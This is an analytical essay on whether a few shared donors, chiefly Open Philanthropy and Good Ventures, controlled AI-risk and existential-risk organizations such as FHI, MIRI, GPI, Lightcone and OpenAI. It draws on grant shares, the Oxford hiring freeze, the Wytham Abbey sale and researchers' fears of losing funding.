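The argument for letting insiders decide grants is that they know things outsiders don't. The Future Fund's experience supports this, because most of its regrantors' grants went to projects the staff would not otherwise have heard of. But nobody needed inside knowledge to find FHI or MIRI, and the staff expected that the best projects they chose themselves would mostly have found funding anyway. Insider knowledge is therefore a good reason to let insiders decide small grants to obscure people, but a weaker one for the large grants to well-known organizations that account for most of the money.

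Inside knowledge might still help a funder judge a famous organization. FHI's 2018 award is a fair test, since Beckstead had worked there and could have known how slowly Oxford hired. A well-informed investigator would suggest the award's condition on hiring. The faculty's freeze was much harder to foresee than slow hiring, so the unspent money doesn't clearly show poor judgment.

Open Philanthropy's published doubts about MIRI and FHI also go further than one would expect from people simply funding their friends. But it then increased its grants to both much faster than it expanded its published reasons for them.

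Support from funders outside the circle is a better check on favouritism. The European Research Council, which had no obvious reason to favour effective altruists, supported work at FHI. So did the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, though Open Philanthropy's staff took part in that process. MIRI has less outside support, mainly an endorsement in one machine learning researcher's review, so the suspicion of favouritism is harder to dismiss for MIRI than for FHI.

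Open Philanthropy's "hits-based" giving makes the question harder to settle. This approach accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and Open Philanthropy argues that some of the best grants of this type will look overconfident and poorly investigated from outside. That may well be true, but outsiders would then struggle to distinguish such grants from ones made out of friendship.

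Rejected applicants would be the natural comparison, but these funders mostly don't publish the names of people they turn down. A commenter on *Announcing the Future Fund* worried that a small team reading many short proposals in a hurry would rely on applicants' reputations. Most of the applications the fund liked came from insiders. That could be because the team relied on reputation, or because insiders wrote better proposals for a fund whose aims they already shared.

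On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the criticism. A small number of people who knew the recipients well decided a large share of the money, and outsiders had few ways to check them. There is no good evidence that they funded work they thought was poor because they liked the people doing it. More likely, they liked the work partly because they had spent years talking to the people who did it, a bias that disclosing a relationship does little to correct.

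The committee's old ballots could help distinguish these possibilities. If members with ties to FHI or MIRI consistently voted to give them more than the other members did, friendship would look more important. Similar votes would be evidence against favouritism by individual members, but the whole committee could have had the same friends.

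## Do shared donors amount to shared control?

A few people chose many of the grants on both sides of the Atlantic, so they had considerable influence over which groups grew. Control would mean that a donor could settle a recipient's decisions even when the recipient would choose otherwise. Open Philanthropy and Bostrom both wanted FHI to study AI, so its work on AI is no evidence of who was in charge. Cases where the donor disagreed with the recipient, or with the recipient's employer, are better evidence.

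### What a donor would need

A donor can control a recipient most directly by holding a majority on its board. A single seat gives the donor information and a chance to argue, but the other directors can outvote it. A donor can also attach conditions to a gift, such as requiring the recipient to sell a building on request. Without such conditions, it can still threaten to stop giving.

How much power a donor gains by threatening to withdraw funding depends on how much of the money the recipient could raise elsewhere. Suppose a charity with a budget of $1 million gets $600,000 from one donor. If other donors would replace $500,000 of that, losing the first donor would cut the charity's budget by 10 percent. If nobody would replace any of it, the cut would be 60 percent, and the donor would have far more power even though it provides the same share of the budget.

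*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, is the classic account of this kind of power and the founding text of resource dependence theory. It argues that an organization depends more on an outsider who supplies something important, can freely decide who gets it, and has few competitors. The outsider may also depend on the organization for something.

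Open Philanthropy needed recipients to meet Good Ventures' targets for giving, and for years it concentrated on finding enough good places for the money. Dropping one of the few established AI risk groups would have made that harder. Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that by the end of 2024 Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted. A donor close to its target can more easily do without a recipient, so threats to withdraw funding have probably become more credible.

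Studies of American foundations describe two ways that donors can steer a movement. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argued that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, drew the NAACP, a civil rights organization, away from its campaign against racial violence and towards education. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundations mostly responded to the civil rights movement's protests and then favoured its professional organizations. Only the influence Francis described comes close to control, because it changed a recipient's course. The foundations in the second study helped some groups outgrow others.

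### How much of a budget came from one donor?

The best figure for dependence on a single donor comes from MIRI, which expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021. That was roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. BERI gave MIRI $300,000 in the same year, half what MIRI had counted on, leaving a shortfall of about 4 percent of a year's budget. If Open Philanthropy had halved its support, the shortfall would have been 30 percent.

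Similar shares can be estimated for a few other periods:

| Recipient and period | Largest donor | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | 60% of income, or just under 40% with the European and Future of Life Institute awards |
| MIRI, about 2010 | Peter Thiel | A third to a half of contributions |
| MIRI, yearly share of the 2017 grant | Open Philanthropy | 54% of the previous year's contributions |
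| FHI, 2018–2021 | Open Philanthropy | Up to about 75% of income |
| MIRI, 2020–2021 | Open Philanthropy | Roughly 60% of predicted budget |

The 75 percent figure is based on the assumption that FHI spent Open Philanthropy's firm commitments evenly over three years, on top of about £1 million a year from elsewhere. FHI left much of the grant unspent, so the true share was lower.

MIRI and FHI each relied heavily on one donor before Open Philanthropy arrived, but afterward they relied on the same one. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it was often hesitant to provide too much of an organization's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at other AI risk grantees than at OpenAI.

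MIRI's research is a fair test of how much control a donor gains by providing a large share of an organization's funding. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted MIRI's main research programme in 2016, but Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in unrestricted support the next year. A donor set on control could have offered money only for other work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* names Beckstead, who also made the case for FHI, as the grant's investigator. MIRI continued its theoretical research for years.

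Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest donor, gave it little or nothing after 2020, and MIRI survived. But in 2020, when a threat to withdraw funding would have been most frightening, nobody at MIRI could have been sure it would survive without that money.

### FHI's donors against FHI's employer

FHI is the clearest test because its main donor wanted it to grow and its employer did not. The employer won.

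Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring in late 2020 and lifted the freeze only occasionally, after negotiation. It also restricted fundraising. During the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project worldwide, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

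FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give FHI more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy was behind the largest donation the faculty had ever received, but it couldn't get the freeze lifted.

Resource dependence theory helps to explain why. Oxford's income is over £2 billion a year, so even the full £4.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had offered FHI was a tiny part of it. The money was also of little use to the faculty, which had to process FHI's contracts and grants but had different academic goals. FHI had become larger than the faculty, and each new donation added administrative work that the faculty could avoid by refusing the money.

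Personal relations made FHI's problems at Oxford worse. Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics. GPI belonged to the same faculty and had the same main donor, but it was more conventional and lasted until July 2025, so the faculty was not simply rejecting Open Philanthropy's money.

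Leaving the university worked for GovAI, which Sandberg says left partly to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI's senior staff also considered leaving but were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They also considered moving to a college or to the physics department, but the move to physics fell through.

In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1996 email that contained a racist claim and a slur. The university suspended him, investigated, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university had attributed the closure to its lack of administrative capacity and said the email played no part.

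Most of this account comes from FHI's staff, and Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's article, receives money from Open Philanthropy. The university issued only a brief statement that it regularly reviews its research structures. It's also unclear how much money donors were still offering by 2024, since Open Philanthropy's last direct award to FHI was in 2021. The hiring freeze is therefore better evidence of the limits of donors' control than the closure is, because donors were clearly willing to pay during the freeze and still couldn't make Oxford hire.

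### Papers against the donor's premises

A donor that controlled the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) would have had good reason to discourage David Thorstad, a philosopher there. GPI lists several of his papers that challenge the case for work on existential risk, including *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* and *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The singularity hypothesis is the idea that machines could rapidly improve their own intelligence, a common reason for worrying about AI.

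Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) addresses a central reason someone might fund this field. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out each century, and every century it survives is equally good. It can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely raises that number to five, and the gain would still be one century if the risk were 1 percent or 50 percent per century.

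One more century would still be a great benefit, but far less than the millions of years that people often mention when arguing for this work. Supporters can reply that the danger may be temporary, and that getting through this century is worth much more if the danger largely disappears afterward. On Thorstad's argument, the case for funding depends on the danger being temporary in this way.

GPI also gave Thorstad a prominent role. He edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with two colleagues, and the book includes a defence of the view he criticizes. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by another GPI philosopher, Teruji Thomas, argues against an idea that Bostrom and Sandberg had helped to develop at FHI. Researchers at the two institutes disagreed while taking money from the same donor.

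Open Philanthropy made two awards to GPI in 2023, the year that *High Risk, Low Reward* appeared in a journal. It made no recorded awards to GPI afterwards, but nothing connects this with Thorstad's work.

This is good evidence that GPI's researchers could publish against the premises of their main donor. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real conflict, because Open Philanthropy may have welcomed the objections. When a foundation pays philosophers to examine its assumptions, rejecting one is part of the work it funds. Open Philanthropy might have been less receptive to criticism of how it chose its grants or treated its recipients.

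### The sale of Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy got its way at Effective Ventures (EV) over Wytham Abbey, which it had helped EV buy as a venue for workshops and conferences. Because the building was so valuable, they had agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy could ask EV to sell it if it proved not to be worth the cost. Open Philanthropy made that request in 2024, and EV's board decided to sell after what EV called input from the major donors.

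Some of those involved would have kept the building. Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the money for it, guessed that continued funding might look unwise by 2026 but wise by the early 2030s. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought the sale was a response to bad publicity. Newspapers and online critics had mocked the purchase of an "effective altruist castle".

The Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated the project denied that publicity was the main reason he did not recommend continuing it, ranking it among his ten most important considerations but not the top three. He compared the running costs with the benefits, such as events that would not otherwise have happened and savings on other venues. The abbey would have met the standard Open Philanthropy used before FTX collapsed, but it failed the stricter one that followed. He admitted that the leadership would probably have examined a recommendation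 to continue more closely than usual, and that this affected how hard he looked for ways to save the project.

EV could legally have refused to sell, but in practice it had very little choice. Refusing would have broken an agreement with the donor that supplied most of its income, and EV would have needed someone else to pay the running costs. The sale went through in November 2025 for £6 million, less than EV had paid, and EV kept the proceeds for its own work and other charities.

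Open Philanthropy's power over the abbey comes closer to control than anything that happened at FHI or MIRI, because it had both a condition agreed in advance and a credible threat. But the condition covered only one building, and EV had accepted that condition when it took the money. This is little evidence that Open Philanthropy could have told GPI's philosophers what to write.

### What a seat on OpenAI's board bought

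Open Philanthropy came closest to formal power over an AI developer with its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems.

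Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from having a part in the lab's decisions, though it thought the money itself would probably do some good too. If a few companies were going to build very powerful AI, it wanted to be close to one of them.

The seat gave Karnofsky a vote but not much leverage. OpenAI had other large sources of money, so Open Philanthropy could not threaten it the way it could have threatened MIRI. Karnofsky also had personal reasons to want good relations with OpenAI. He was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They could help a donor influence a company, but they could equally make the donor slower to criticize it.

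In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the critic Ben Hoffman (2017) thought OpenAI gained more from the deal than Open Philanthropy did, because the approval of a respected funder of AI safety was worth more to OpenAI than the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Its earlier awards to FHI, MIRI and CHAI support his count, since they total less than a third of the $30 million grant.

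One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who seems to have known the negotiations well, said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but cautioned that it is hard to know what would have happened without a particular board member. OpenAI's leaders might have discussed these subjects anyway, since Open Philanthropy had chosen to work with them partly because they shared its concerns.

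Even a majority of the board later proved to have less control over OpenAI than its formal powers suggested. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. A single board seat would have given a donor little control, especially when OpenAI could manage without that donor's money.

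### Good Ventures walks away

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. It said that its leaders could not engage properly with so many subjects and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work. Open Philanthropy's yearly giving had recently passed $750 million (Berger 2024), so if nearly all of it came from Good Ventures, the cuts came to at most about $38 million a year.

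The decision is good evidence that Good Ventures had control over Open Philanthropy, but not over the organizations that received grants. Good Ventures normally gave its advisers a lot of freedom because it relied on their research, but it made this decision itself. Berger said that his staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems could have moral standing, and that Good Ventures would not fund that research. FHI had begun a programme on the question in its last years. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider such grants again.

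Moskovitz gave some of his reasons in online discussions: he accepted responsibility for what his money supported, didn't have time to check everything himself, and didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave it all to his advisers. He also said that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors rather than his formal position, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. His explanation is consistent with Pfeffer and Salancik's argument that organizations depend more on a funder when they have few alternatives.

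Lightcone was among those affected. According to a contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Habryka said that Lightcone could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Earlier, by Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy had kept Lightcone waiting for six months and then, around the spring of 2023, declined to fund anything except LessWrong.

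If the aim was to change Lightcone's behavior, it failed. Habryka publicly argued that Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grants, taken together, were bad for the world. Lightcone kept going with help from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and in 2026 it also received some of Moskovitz's money through SFF.

Good Ventures doesn't seem to have offered to keep funding Lightcone if it changed. Once Good Ventures had withdrawn, it could no longer influence Lightcone by threatening to leave. The withdrawal may have had a stronger effect on people Good Ventures still supported, who could see that they might lose their funding too. Habryka told Moskovitz that Open Philanthropy's staff had become more cautious about what they would support or say. Moskovitz took Habryka's word for this and said he had not intended it.

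### Fear of losing funds

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, at a similar centre in Cambridge, argued that one approach dominated their field, existential risk research, and that many of that approach's assumptions about technology and the value of the far future were open to dispute. In a post accompanying the paper, Cremer said that some colleagues had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders, and that she and Kemp had worried about their own funding. She wanted the field to break up its large funding bodies and deliberately fund critical work.

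Self-censorship is hard to detect from outside. Suppose 20 researchers each think of a paper that their institute's donor would dislike, and five drop the idea while 15 publish. An observer finds 15 critical papers and concludes that researchers can speak freely. Thorstad's papers and Habryka's complaints have the same limitation as evidence, because they come from people who did speak.

Young researchers on short contracts would have the most to fear from a shared donor, and they would also be the least visible. FHI hired people for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30 percent of them were offered an extension. The others would soon need another job, very possibly at an organization with the same donor. A supervisor's suggestion to wait a year before publishing would be enough to influence them, without a threat from anyone at Open Philanthropy.

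One reply is that Cremer and Kemp did publish, and that Cremer worked at FHI, whose founder had developed many of the ideas they attacked. FHI received its last direct award from Open Philanthropy in November 2021, a month before the paper came out. The faculty's freeze, already a year old, is a much simpler explanation for the end of the awards than retaliation, and Open Philanthropy still helped to pay for offices that FHI shared in December 2022.

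Defenders can also point out that Cremer described a fear among colleagues, not a threat from a donor. That distinction matters much less for judging whether the donors' money affected what people wrote than for judging whether the donors behaved badly, since people can censor themselves over a threat they have only imagined.

Other sources of money also come with pressures. In its early years FHI had to produce papers that conventional academics would recognize, and it took on insurance research to pay its bills. General support from Open Philanthropy gave it more freedom to choose its subjects. If a research council had replaced Open Philanthropy, FHI's staff might have worried less about offending effective altruists and more about seeming eccentric to a panel of professors. Having several donors who disagree with one another would help most, which is close to what Cremer asked for.

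Some researchers almost certainly censored themselves, given her account and the incentives, but the extent is unknown. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had dropped or softened work because of a donor, and compare people in permanent jobs with people on short contracts. If the fear of losing funds matters, people on short contracts should report doing this much more often.

### Choosing people who already agree

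Donors can change a field without telling anyone what to do. Suppose there are ten research groups of ten people each, and five of the groups agree with a donor about AI. The donor pays for those five to double in size. Two-thirds of the researchers in the field now agree with the donor, up from half, though nobody has changed their mind.

Donor control is probably not the main reason Oxford and the Bay Area resemble each other, since FHI and MIRI were already close before they shared donors. Open Philanthropy also did not want complete agreement. It listed "different starting assumptions and biases" among its reasons for working with OpenAI, because it hoped the disagreements would be productive.

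Over a long period, it can be hard to tell whether donors are selecting groups or controlling them. A group that loses its grant may shrink while one that keeps its grant hires, and a new group may choose a subject because it knows what donors like. Its founders might sincerely believe in that subject and still have chosen another if they had had different donors. The best evidence of control would be an established group that changed its work soon after a donor arrived and changed back when the donor left. The closest match in FHI's history is its insurance research for Amlin, which ended when Amlin's funding did. Nothing as clear seems to have happened with Open Philanthropy or Tallinn.

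### Could one side control the other?

A shared donor may have power over two recipients without giving either of them power over the other. Even if Moskovitz could have told both FHI and MIRI what to study, neither organization could have told the other what to do.

Shared control would require one side to have its own power over the other's money or board. The closest case was the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 grant to GovAI, an Oxford organization. Habryka, who headed a Berkeley organization, was one of the fund's managers at the time and so had a say in the grant. But Open Philanthropy gave GovAI 14 times as much a few months later, so the fund could hardly have controlled it. In the other direction, Beckstead and MacAskill had influence over the FTX Future Fund's award to Lightcone, but it was a single award, and the fund collapsed within the year.

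BERI had a more practical kind of influence over the Oxford institutes, because FHI and GovAI relied on its services and poor service could have caused them real trouble. But this gave BERI little control, because its clients could replace it, as GovAI did when it switched to another charity after leaving the university.

Open Philanthropy is in San Francisco, so it could be counted as part of the Bay Area side. In that case, Californians had a great deal of influence over how large FHI, GPI and GovAI could become. But that influence belonged to a grantmaker and its donors, not to MIRI or Lightcone. Open Philanthropy stopped making large grants to MIRI and stopped funding most of Lightcone's work while it was still funding GPI and giving more to GovAI. If MIRI and Lightcone had been able to direct Open Philanthropy's money, they would surely have protected their own grants first.
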